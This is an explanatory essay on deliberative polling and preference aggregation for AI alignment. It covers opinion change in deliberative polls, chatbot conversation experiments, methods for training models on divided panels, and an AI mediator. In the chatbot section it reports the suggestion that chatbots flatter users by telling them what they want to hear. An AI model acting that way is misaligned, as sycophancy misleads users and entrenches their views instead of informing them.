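Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, tested the objection on 21 deliberative polls, most of them in Britain and the United States. The polls involved 5,736 people in 372 small groups and covered 139 issues. Each group's discussion of one issue counts as a case, which gives 2,601 cases. The researchers put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and measured three changes:

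- Homogenisation is the fall in the standard deviation of a group's opinions.
- Polarisation is the movement of the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has polarised by 0.1, and one that goes from 0.6 to 0.5 scores −0.1.
- Domination is the movement of the group's average towards the starting average of its more advantaged members, meaning men, the better educated or the better off.

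If social pressure caused the changes, each of these should happen in far more than half of cases. Luskin and colleagues expect an honest weighing of arguments to produce each about as often as its opposite.

Random assignment to groups makes this a reasonable test. If participants chose their own groups, like-minded people would sit together, and nobody could tell whether the discussion made them alike or they already were. With random assignment, groups differ at the start only by chance. Everyone at a poll also receives the same briefing and hears the same experts, so these can't explain why one group moves differently from another. Random groups are also usually mixed, so their members hear a wider range of arguments than members of Sunstein's like-minded groups would.

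| Change | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination (by gender, education, income or all three) | 44.7–48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

Of the three, only homogenisation happened more often than not, and it was slight. The standard deviation fell by about as much as it would if the two people at opposite ends of a group of twenty each moved a tenth of the scale inwards. Groups moved away from the nearer extreme slightly more often than towards it. More and less advantaged members moved towards each other, and the more advantaged moved slightly further.

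Individual answers changed more than these small averages suggest. They moved by about 0.2 on average, a fifth of the scale, although some of that is the ordinary inconsistency of people who answer twice. A group's average and spread, like a Delphi panel's tally, stay the same if two members swap ratings. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), another study of deliberative polls, therefore measures separately how far people move relative to one another. It also measures whether people with extreme views soften them, using the correlation between first answers and later changes. Regression to the mean tends to make that correlation negative even when nobody changes their mind, so it means little without a control group.

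The same effect may account for some of the moderation that Luskin and colleagues found. A more serious difficulty is that group pressure could push groups towards the extremes while the briefing pulled everyone towards the middle, and the two effects could cancel out in the average. Comparing groups on the same proposal would be a better test, but the averages in the table don't allow it. Suppose one group starts at 0.45 and another at 0.65, and both have the same briefing. If such groups regularly ended up further apart than they began, the cause would have to be something inside the groups.

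One of the four authors, James Fishkin, invented the deliberative poll, but they have published their data for others to check. They credit the design of the polls and don't claim that all discussion is harmless. The polls use random samples, never ask groups to reach a joint decision, and discourage votes or shows of hands during the discussion. They acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence about the effects of particular design features. If they are right about interim votes, a Delphi panel has a disadvantage, because its organisers send everyone the equivalent of a show of hands after every round.

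### Did the people who learned most change most?

Ruling out strong group pressure is easier than showing that reasons changed participants' minds. Researchers have tried to show the latter since the first deliberative poll, in which 301 people met in Manchester in April 1994 to discuss crime. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) examined how much of the change in their opinions came from learning about the subject. Later analyses of deliberative polls found that the participants who learned the most accounted for a disproportionate share of the net change in opinion.

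That is what one would expect if information changed people's minds. But participants weren't randomly assigned to learn more, and someone who pays close attention will pick up both the facts and the mood of the group. The political scientist Marina Lindell cites studies in which people who knew less changed their opinions more. The two findings are compatible, since people who know little have the most to learn, but they also have the best reason to defer to others.

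In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, Sanders examined a three-day poll held before the European Parliament elections of June 2009. Compared with a control group, participants became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate change and more favourable to the EU. Sanders considered five explanations and found none of them satisfactory: sampling bias, increased knowledge, the quality of discussion, pressure to conform within small groups, and the influence of other people at the event, such as experts and moderators. These findings give little reason to be sure that deliberative polls work through either learning or conformity.

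Averages for a whole group may be too crude to show why opinions changed. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, recorded who said what at a nationally representative event, how good each argument was, and whom it was addressed to. Well-justified arguments that one participant addressed directly to another consistently predicted opinion change, and this kind of persuasion explained more of the change than gains in knowledge did. This is some of the better evidence that reasons change minds, because people who only wanted to fit in would not need a good argument. But it is still a correlation, and people may put more effort into arguing with someone who already seems ready to be convinced.

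### Did the changes last?

A genuine change of mind should last when the group is absent, so researchers have gone back to participants months later. The best-known case is America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a weekend in September 2019, with another 844 people as a control group. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) focus on 26 proposals that divided Republicans and Democrats most sharply. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' averages had moved significantly closer on 20 of them, while the control group had hardly changed. Participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy, so the event didn't just push everyone in one political direction.

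Ten months later, participants' opinions had moved most of the way back to where they started, and the long-term effect on these proposals appeared to vanish once the researchers compared participants with the control group.

As with the Delphi panels whose convergence faded, this could mean either that participants had conformed to the group or that they later forgot the arguments. They had also spent the intervening months in a bitter election campaign, probably hearing mostly their own party's side. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a poll is meant to record what people think when the arguments are fresh, and that its recommendations don't lose their value when memories fade. That is a fair defence of the poll as a form of consultation, but it doesn't explain why people changed their minds.

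Some effects did last. Participants followed the 2020 campaign more closely than the controls and were more likely to think their own political opinions worth listening to. In October 2020, they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points among the controls. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to participants becoming more politically engaged. Group pressure is an unlikely explanation, since the group had dispersed a year earlier, but lasting engagement doesn't show that the original changes on policy were genuine.

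A later poll in the series, held online in 2022, dealt with elections and voting rights. Helena's *America in One Room*, a follow-up report by the organisation behind the project, gives the results after about three months:

| Position | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| For restoring the vote to people who leave prison | 50% | 65% | 58% |
| Against letting parties challenge voters and counts | 49% | 72% | 59% |
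| For ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| For auditing a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% |

Participants kept roughly half of the change on the first three proposals and all of it on the fourth. Helena reports only changes that were still significant compared with the control group at three months, so these are among the more durable results. More of the change lasted than in the earlier poll, perhaps because the follow-up came sooner or because people had weaker party loyalties to return to on ballot audits than on immigration.

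Knowledge seems to last better than opinions. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* describes a Danish poll on joining the euro in which participants still showed gains in knowledge three months later. They had learned the arguments they disagreed with as well as those they accepted. At least 20 per cent also changed their minds more than once during the event, which doesn't look like a steady drift towards a majority.

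### Do people who share reasons reach similar conclusions?

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, look for signs of reasoning in the pattern of people's answers. If a group has reasoned well together, any two members should agree about what to do roughly as much as they agree about the considerations. To calculate their measure of this, the Deliberative Reason Index, the researchers ask participants to arrange about 20 to 40 statements about an issue from "most agree" to "most disagree" and to rank a handful of policy options.

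For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation for the considerations, *c*, and another for the preferences, *p*. A correlation of 1 means that the two people gave the same order, and −1 means that they gave opposite orders. The pair's inconsistency is then

d = |c − p| / √2

On a graph of *p* against *c*, this is the pair's distance from the diagonal where the two are equal. The index combines every pair's distance and rescales the result so that a higher score means more consistency. A group whose answers look random scores about 0.

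Suppose Ada, Ben and Ines from the fictional panel sort statements about medicine and chatbots, then rank five possible replies to the antidepressant question. Ada and Ben start with nearly the same ranking but different reasons. Ben and Ines share many concerns about patients' safety but rank the replies quite differently. In the discussion, Ben learns that the chatbot could check for relapse every week and changes his ranking, but nobody changes their view of the considerations.

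| Pair | *c* | *p* before | *d* before | *p* after | *d* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Ben and Ines | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| Ada and Ines | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.07 | −0.5 | 0.07 |

The average distance falls from 0.38 to 0.07, so the index rises. But the three are no closer to consensus, because Ben has moved towards Ines and away from Ada. A Delphi consensus threshold would show no progress, although each person's ranking now fits what they think about the issue.

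Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 deliberative forums, and it rose in 16. The most striking case was a citizens' jury of 12 people in Queensland, Australia, who discussed a road through a rainforest, where the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. In a study in Uppsala, Sweden, it rose in both groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the surveys. It rose more in the group whose members first worked out their own rules for the discussion and did mindfulness exercises. Across the 19 forums, such activities at the start made the biggest difference.

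According to Niemeyer and colleagues, conformity should lower the index, because people would agree more about preferences without agreeing more about considerations. But that depends on where the group starts. Before the Queensland jury met, its members agreed much more about considerations than about what to do with the road, a pattern the researchers describe as typical of many of their cases. In such a group, pressure to agree on preferences would narrow the gap between the two kinds of agreement. A pair with a *c* of 0.6 and a *p* of 0.1 has a distance of 0.35. If pressure alone raised *p* to 0.6, the distance would be 0 and the pair would look perfectly reasonable.

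The researchers concede that the index would also rise if people conformed on both considerations and preferences. They reply that pairs who still disagreed about both also moved closer to the diagonal, which pressure to agree wouldn't explain, and that participants answered in private and so had nothing to gain by conforming. The second reply is weaker, since some of Asch's students followed the majority even when they wrote their answers down.

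The groups are also small. With twelve jurors, each belongs to 11 of the 66 pairs, so one person's unusual answers can noticeably affect the score. Scores from different surveys are not directly comparable because they depend on which statements the researchers chose. The index is most useful for catching agreement like Ada and Ben's at the start, when two people give the same answer for conflicting reasons.

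### What happens without a group?

Another way to find out what the group contributes is to remove it. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk one-to-one with a chatbot about proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. Of the 65 proposals, 36 came from Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots and 29 from America in One Room polls on taxes, benefits, climate and voting. They wanted to test whether chatbots influence people in a desirable way, using the polls as the standard. That assumes the polls change minds mainly through reasons, but the same data can help test this assumption.

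The researchers randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, talked to the chatbot, and rated them again. Three-quarters discussed the topic, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers suggested that participants treat the chatbot as a discussion partner, and didn't tell the models to persuade anyone.

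About 44 per cent of those who discussed the topic said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals tended to gain or lose support in these conversations as they had in the polls. This association was significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). It was not significant among people who talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26), but that group was only a third as large, so a weak association would have been harder to detect. The six models had similar effects, though all six now have successors that might behave differently.

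If ten minutes with a chatbot moves average opinion in the same direction as a weekend with other people, pressure from those people is unlikely to be the main cause of the direction. The arguments and facts are the obvious thing that the two have in common. But a chatbot could also move people with one-sided or faulty arguments, as the researchers point out in a later essay, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*

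The spread of opinion changed differently. In the polls, the standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 on a 0–10 scale. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on those about chatbots. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 in the polls but barely changed after the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). Convergence therefore seems to depend on some feature of deliberative polls that private conversations lack.

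Hewitt and colleagues suggest that disagreement is what's missing from conversations with chatbots. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. If a chatbot encourages supporters of a wealth tax to support it more and opponents to oppose it more, opinions spread out. A group that includes opponents would be less likely to tell each member what they want to hear. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and their essay says of it, "We're not sure." One way to test it would be to instruct some models to challenge users and others to agree with them.

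The wider spread could have causes other than flattery. People in a poll all read the same briefing, whereas each chatbot user steers the conversation and may hear different facts. People who started at a neutral 5 may also have formed an opinion on one side or the other, which would widen the spread even if the chatbot didn't encourage them.

The conversations may not have widened opinion at all. The rise was significant when comparing people's ratings before and after, but it didn't differ significantly from the change among people who talked about travel (p = 0.07). Some of the rise may come from answering twice. The firmer finding is that private conversations didn't narrow opinion, while the polls did.

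The narrowing in the polls was small too. A fall of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10 equals 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, which matches the average homogenisation that Luskin and colleagues found within small groups. Even if group pressure caused all of the narrowing, that would still be a minor part of what happens in a deliberative poll. The narrowing also doesn't prove that there was pressure, because hearing an opponent's reasons can bring people closer together too.

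### Thinking first and talking afterwards

Some of the attitude change in a deliberative forum may happen before anyone speaks. In a 2003 study of citizens' juries, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found that jurors' attitudes changed more while they took in information and reflected than during the formal discussions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) took up this idea in an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three.

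Participants each read a short neutral text about one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (the health programme for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by the police. They gave their opinion and then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to an AI model, answering its questions about what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing. The rest watched an irrelevant video. All the participants then discussed the policy in an anonymous text chat.

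The main outcome was discussion quality, which the researchers scored on criteria such as justification, respect for counterarguments and efforts to build consensus. Groups that had reflected with the AI model scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and about 62 per cent of them scored above the median video group. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start, and there was no sign of it in groups where everyone leaned the same way.

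Google's Gemma 4, the AI model that had guided the reflection, also produced these scores, so it may have given higher scores to the style of argument it had encouraged in participants. The researchers report that its scores agreed well with another model's scores and with human ratings of 108 messages, but scores that are mostly accurate can still slightly favour one condition.

A secondary result, the changes of opinion, bears more directly on the group's role. Before any discussion, 30.1 per cent of people who reflected with the AI model changed their rating, compared with 23.0 per cent of those who wrote alone and 17.4 per cent of those who watched the video. During the discussion, the order reversed, with people who had watched the video moving by 0.70 points on a seven-point scale and people who had reflected with the AI model by 0.55. By the end, the average change since the first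 rating was nearly the same in size and direction in all three conditions, at between 0.73 and 0.79 points.

Reflection seems to have brought about some of the change that discussion would otherwise have produced. That is easier to explain if people were responding to considerations they could also think of alone than if they were responding to one another's approval. Discussion still narrowed opinion in every condition, reducing the distance between a group's most extreme members by 0.37 points after the video, 0.45 after solitary writing and 0.56 after reflection with the AI model. Li and colleagues suggest that reflection prepares people to build consensus. Their discussion scores can't confirm that the consensus was genuine, because a participant who gives way to avoid an argument can still write a polite, well-justified message.

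## What should be done with the disagreement that remains?

Discussion usually narrows disagreement only a little, so even a well-run panel or poll is likely to end divided. Suppose the developer expands the fictional antidepressant panel to 100 people. After discussion, 60 accept a chatbot that gives users a schedule for coming off the drug, and 40 reject it. The developer can run more rounds in the hope of agreement, or decide what to do with the split.

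### Is full agreement worth pursuing?

The practical case for a single answer is that a chatbot has to do something when a user asks, and contradictory labels are hard to learn from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes both disagreement among annotators and their mistakes as "label noise", though it adds that some tasks may have no single correct preference.

A chatbot needs a default, and a 60–40 vote can supply one without further agreement. The default needn't apply to every user. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan.

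Whether contradictory labels do harm depends on why they conflict. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, point out that favouring the majority removes noise from the data if the disagreement is random error. But people who have discussed a question have had a chance to correct misreadings, so less of their remaining disagreement is likely to be error. Outvoting the dissenters is therefore easier to justify before deliberation than after it.

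Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the AI association AAAI, tested what conflicting labels do to training. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 chatbot replies on five-point scales, with about three raters per reply. The raters' scores differed on about 85 per cent of the replies. The researchers then trained seven fairly small models on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreement in five ways:

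| What the models trained on | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked best and insisting on agreement worked worst. But insisting on agreement (last row) wasn't a fair test, because it left the models only about 15 per cent of the replies to learn from. Comparing averaging (second row) with taking the first rater's score is more informative. Both reduce each reply's ratings to one number, but averaging did far better and nearly matched keeping every rating. Counting the dissenters seems to have helped more than preserving a record of their dissent. The study used another AI model to score toxicity, so it doesn't show whether the dissenters would have liked the results.

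Political theorists have a different reason for wanting consensus. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, trace it to Rousseau's idea that people who must live under a collective decision remain free if they all want it. In a later version of the idea, a decision is legitimate if it could be the object of "free and reasoned agreement among equals". Even a unanimous panel of 100 people would struggle to meet Rousseau's standard for a chatbot, because they can't consent on behalf of millions of users.

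Critics of consensus reply that pursuing unity can silence people. Dryzek and Niemeyer mention radical groups of the 1970s that hid informal oppression by forbidding dissent. They also mention the philosopher Iris Marion Young's argument that appeals to the common good tend to favour the powerful. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes a similar complaint about majority labels. It adds that the harm accumulates, because a user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a chatbot that matches none of those tastes.

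A majority label can leave out the views of the people a reply affects most, but only if those people are in the minority. The 40 who reject the schedule might be mostly patients who have been through withdrawal, or mostly lawyers. Ines, who accepts it, was worried about patients too.

The critics' other main premise, that value conflicts aren't errors, fits Ada's objection to companies practising medicine, and Rowe and Wright's warning against forcing a consensus applies to disagreements like hers. The premise doesn't fit Ben's worry about relapse, which is partly a prediction that evidence could confirm or refute, so more rounds might settle a question like his.

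### Training on the majority or on the whole split

Training on the majority label ignores the 40 objectors. As in the video-game example, standard training on all 100 labels can still produce a chatbot that gives the schedule about 98 per cent of the time. Slocum and colleagues calculate that, with a penalty β of 0.1, an 80–20 split produces a chatbot that gives the majority's preferred reply 99.9999 per cent of the time. Developers have often used values as low as 0.01, which would leave even a 40 per cent minority with almost no chance of seeing its preferred reply.

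Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty for doing two jobs at once: it keeps the model close to the original, and it keeps its replies varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, controls the two separately. If the original model is equally likely to give either reply, the odds of the schedule are (0.6 / 0.4) to the power 1/α, where a higher α preserves more variety:

| α | How often the chatbot gives the schedule |
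|---|---|
| 0.1 (same as standard training with β at 0.1) | 98% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 60% |

At an α of 1, the chatbot matches the panel. In experiments, however, intermediate values of α worked best, because the quality of replies fell when α was too high.

Matching the panel also treats users oddly, since chance would decide who gets a schedule. If users are divided as the panel is, the 60 per cent who want the schedule would get it 60 per cent of the time, and the rest would avoid it 40 per cent of the time. Overall, 52 per cent of users would get the reply they prefer, compared with 60 per cent if the chatbot always gave the schedule. The minority does better than under majority rule, but anyone who didn't get the schedule could ask again, and would have a 94 per cent chance of getting it within three attempts. This approach suits questions of opinion, such as how best to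 reduce income inequality, better than decisions about whether to provide something risky.

Dierking and colleagues propose varying the answers across different questions instead. The developer sets a target mix of views, and training penalises the model for straying from it. With a 60–40 target, the chatbot might take the cautious side on 40 per cent of disputed medical questions, so the minority would consistently get its way on some of them. In a preliminary test with two settings, the method moved a model's mix of views closer to the target. The researchers leave open how developers should choose the target. The minority also might not get its way on the questions it cares about most.

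### Can a model learn which questions divide people?

In *FGD-Align*, another paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, Pan, Yu and colleagues try to train models that are confident only where people agree. Their method turns each annotator's judgement of a pair of replies into a range, so that "slightly better" becomes 0.6 to 0.8, and combines the ranges into one score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 pushes the model firmly towards one reply, while a score near 0.5 pushes it about equally towards both.

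They tested a model with seven billion parameters on 200 pairs from MultiPref on which annotators had agreed and 200 on which they had not:

| Training | Correct on agreed pairs | Score on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 72.5% | 0.920 |
| Standard, on majority labels | 79.5% | 0.900 |
| FGD-Align | 90.0% | 0.921 |

The score in the last column is 1 minus the average distance between the model's predicted preference and an even split. A model that predicted 50–50 every time would score 1, and one that always predicted 100–0 would score 0.5. FGD-Align therefore did almost no better on disputed pairs than the original model, but it learned the agreed cases without becoming overconfident about the disputed ones.

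This score can't support Pan and colleagues' further claim that their method better preserves minority preferences, because it treats an even split as ideal whatever the real division. A model that correctly predicted a 60–40 split would lose marks. The method also gives less weight to annotators who are far from the rest. With the published settings, the annotator furthest from the consensus in a group of four gets about 7 per cent of the weight, compared with 25 per cent in a plain average.

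### Giving some people more weight

A developer who thinks patients have more at stake could count their votes more heavily. If 20 of the 100 panellists have taken antidepressants and 15 of them reject the schedule, counting their votes double reduces support from 60 to 54 per cent. Counting them triple produces a tie, and any higher weight makes rejection the majority view. This can protect people whom a simple majority would overrule, but the result depends on the weight, and a developer who sets it after seeing the votes can choose the outcome, as with a consensus threshold.

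Weighting also works best when the members of a group agree with one another. Ali and colleagues measured this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On toxicity, it was only 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. In this study, how the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whether they came from women or men. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic replies than models trained on men's, but the difference (0.035) was less than half the gap between training on every rating and training on the majority rating (0.084).

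### User choice and replies that state the dispute

If people disagree about what they want for themselves, letting users choose serves the minority well. Someone who doesn't want a schedule can turn it off, although the default still favours the majority and the minority has to find the setting. Letting users choose doesn't resolve Ada's objection, because she objects to the company giving a schedule to anyone.

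Training on one side of a disagreement can also damage a model's ability to offer a choice between sides. Dierking and colleagues trained three models on one side of disputes about cultural values, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. The favoured side soon dominated the models' default answers. With more training, the models became worse at taking the other side even when instructed to, and usually could no longer identify which answer matched that side.

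In one of the models, both abilities fell to nearly zero. A little extra training in matching answers to views brought both back above 90 per cent and left the default mostly unchanged. Some of that recovery may come from practice, because the training questions were worded much like those in the test. The original training was also deliberately one-sided, so ordinary products may lose less of these abilities. A developer who offers such a setting should check that it works after training.

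The chatbot could also tell users that people disagree about schedules and explain why. Every user would then see the minority's reasons, which the other options don't guarantee. But the reply must still either include the schedule or leave it out, so one side loses on the main point. Stating the dispute works better for questions of opinion, where an account of the positions can be a complete answer. The reply should also say roughly how many people hold each view, or a 95–5 split could look like an even one. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues tested such replies.

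### When every reply loses to another

So far, the panel has judged only the schedule. Suppose the developer now asks the 100 people to rank it against Ada's warning without a schedule and a refusal:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 people | Schedule | Warning | Refusal |
| 40 people | Warning | Refusal | Schedule |
| 25 people | Refusal | Schedule | Warning |

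The 60 people who accepted the schedule fall into two groups. Thirty-five want the chatbot to help as much as it can. The other 25 would rather leave the matter to doctors, but think that if a chatbot does answer, it should answer fully, because a warning alone frightens people and leaves them to work out the doses themselves.

When people vote between two replies at a time, the schedule beats the warning by 60 to 40, the warning beats the refusal by 75 to 25, and the refusal beats the schedule by 65 to 35. Every reply loses to one of the others, even though each person's ranking is consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

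The order of voting then decides the result. If the panel first votes between the schedule and the warning, and then between the winner and the refusal, the refusal wins. If it first votes between the warning and the refusal, the schedule wins. A Bradley-Terry reward model hides the problem because it has to put all three replies on one scale. If each pair is compared equally often, it ranks the replies by total votes: 115 for the warning, 95 for the schedule and 90 for the refusal. The chatbot would learn to favour the warning, although 60 of the 100 people prefer the schedule to it.

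### How discussion can remove the cycle

The cycle disappears if people can place the options along a shared line. The line could be how much help the chatbot gives, from refusal through warning to schedule. A person's preferences are single-peaked on this line if they have a favourite and like the other options less the further those options are from it in either direction. The first two groups already fit this pattern, but the 25 don't because they rank the middle option last.

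Suppose the discussion persuades the 25 that a warning is a reasonable halfway point, so they now rank the refusal first, the warning second and the schedule third. The warning then beats the schedule by 65 to 35 and the refusal by 75 to 25. Nobody's first choice has changed, so the panel is still just as divided about which reply is best. But it now has a stable winner, the warning, which is the first choice of the median person on the line.

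List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, looked for this effect in nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues. For each issue, they found the line that fitted the most participants and calculated the share whose rankings were single-peaked on it. That share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. The largest rise, from 52 to 80 per cent, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue.

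Participants didn't generally come to agree on the best option. List and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen participants share a favourite. The index rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. This counts against simple conformity, which should have made favourites more alike.

But conformity can also make cycles rarer. *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007) simulated agents who copied the majority among others with similar rankings. Cycles became less common once each agent had a wide enough circle to copy, but fewer different rankings survived. Real participants might also adopt a ranking from politicians they support. List and colleagues reply that the share rose more among participants who knew the most at the end (15 points) than among the rest (5 points). This is some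 evidence of learning, though only a correlation.

The New Haven poll provided a better test by having half the participants discuss the airport first and tax sharing second, while the other half did the reverse. In both halves, most or all of the change in opinion on tax sharing came around the time they discussed it, so the change probably wasn't just an effect of answering twice.

On all 13 issues in the study, one option already beat or tied with every other before anyone deliberated, so the study doesn't show deliberation breaking actual cycles. Deliberation changed the degree of protection against cycles, but three issues that had already received a lot of public attention showed no overall gain. Deliberation might help more with disputes about chatbots, since many people have barely thought about the questions involved.

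A single line may also leave out part of the dispute. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) notes that cycles can return when preferences depend on more than one dimension. The antidepressant question has at least two dimensions, the risk to patients and the company's right to give medical advice. Organisers could word the question so that only one stands out, but that would ignore Ada's objection to get a tidier ranking.

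Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that agreement on a shared line is much more demanding than its supporters suppose, and that it works against a variety of views. They have a point. In the example, the 25 had a sensible reason for thinking a warning worse than either alternative, and the cycle ended only because they gave it up.

### Agreeing on which views are legitimate

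In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) propose a broader goal, meta-consensus, as an ideal outcome of deliberation. People can reach it while still disagreeing about what to do. They may accept that the other side's values are legitimate, that its disputed beliefs are credible, or that certain options are the ones worth considering. This last kind of agreement includes a shared line and an agreement to rule out some options.

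Their earlier paper describes a meeting of 60 to 70 people in Colorado to advise the state on HIV prevention. They included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. Neither side converted the other, but they agreed that prevention methods had to suit communities with "a range of moral perspectives". They recommended both moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men, though each side still objected to one of these measures. When people later began discussing whether being gay was a choice, the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

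The citizens' jury on the Queensland rainforest road came to see its five options as a choice between closing the road and keeping it open in some form. Voting cycles require at least three options, so none could occur once the choice was between two. The jurors still disagreed, with seven of the 12 in favour of closure.

Whoever frames an issue can also create meta-consensus. Before an Australian deliberative poll on becoming a republic, 83 per cent of participants already had single-peaked preferences along one dimension. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that political leaders may have caused this by portraying the proposed republic as a project for politicians. After deliberation, participants ordered the options from republican to monarchist instead. The share with single-peaked preferences fell slightly, to 78 per cent, but the new ordering may have been more their own.

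A chatbot's developer could ask each panellist which reply they prefer and which other replies they consider legitimate, even if they would vote against those replies. If nearly everyone accepted both the schedule and the warning, the developer could make one the default and offer the other as a setting. The 40 objectors might still dislike the schedule but accept that a responsible chatbot could provide it. Ada might not, in which case any agreement about which options are legitimate would not include her.

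## How does a group's position become a change in a model?

Suppose the antidepressant panel decides that a chatbot may give users a schedule for coming off the drug if it also checks regularly for signs of relapse. Someone then has to write this as a principle that covers requests the panel never saw, turn the principle into training data, train a model, and test whether its replies have changed. The panellists usually take no part in these steps, so each step can distort their position without their knowing.

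### Finding words a group will accept

The Habermas Machine is an AI system that drafts a statement for a group and revises it after hearing the members' objections. Its makers at Google DeepMind named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question:

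1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafted many candidate statements for the group. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and software combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election.
3. Participants ranked the leading candidates themselves, and the winner went back to the group.
4. Each person privately wrote a critique of the winner.
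5. The system used the critiques to write revised statements. Participants ranked these too, then chose between the original winner and the revised one.

The statement serves the same purpose as controlled feedback in a Delphi panel, but a model writes it and it includes no median or vote tally.

In 75 groups, participants compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant who had received some training and could earn a bonus for a winning statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over people who weren't professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length.

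Critiques made the statements more popular. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have favoured it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers recruited another 50 groups and compared revisions that used the groups' critiques with revisions by a version of the machine that was not given them. The groups ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher.

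### Did the machine change minds, and did the minority count?

Participants also stated their own positions before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the share of a group on one side minus the share on the other, so a group split 80–20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose after sessions with the machine, but not when participants exchanged opinions without a mediator. So neither answering twice nor reading other people's opinions can explain the rise.

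The shift could still reflect either learning or conformity. Support for the majority position grew, but when a group of five goes from 3–2 to 4–1, the majority's lead grows by 40 points whatever made one person switch. Conformity is a little harder to dismiss because, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, the machine doesn't inform participants. Unlike people in a deliberative poll, they could learn only from one another's arguments as the machine presented them.

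The researchers checked whether minority views were underrepresented by comparing the meaning of the group statements with the meaning of each person's text. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, while the revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight. Perhaps dissenters had more to object to in the first statements, so their critiques gave the machine more information to use in the revision.

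A statement can cover a minority's view at length and still recommend what the minority opposes. A statement for the antidepressant panel could spend two sentences on Ada's objection to companies practising medicine and then recommend the schedule. It would resemble what she wrote, but the chatbot would do what she opposed. Outside judges compared the machine's statements with the human mediators' and found no clear difference in whether they included the minority view.

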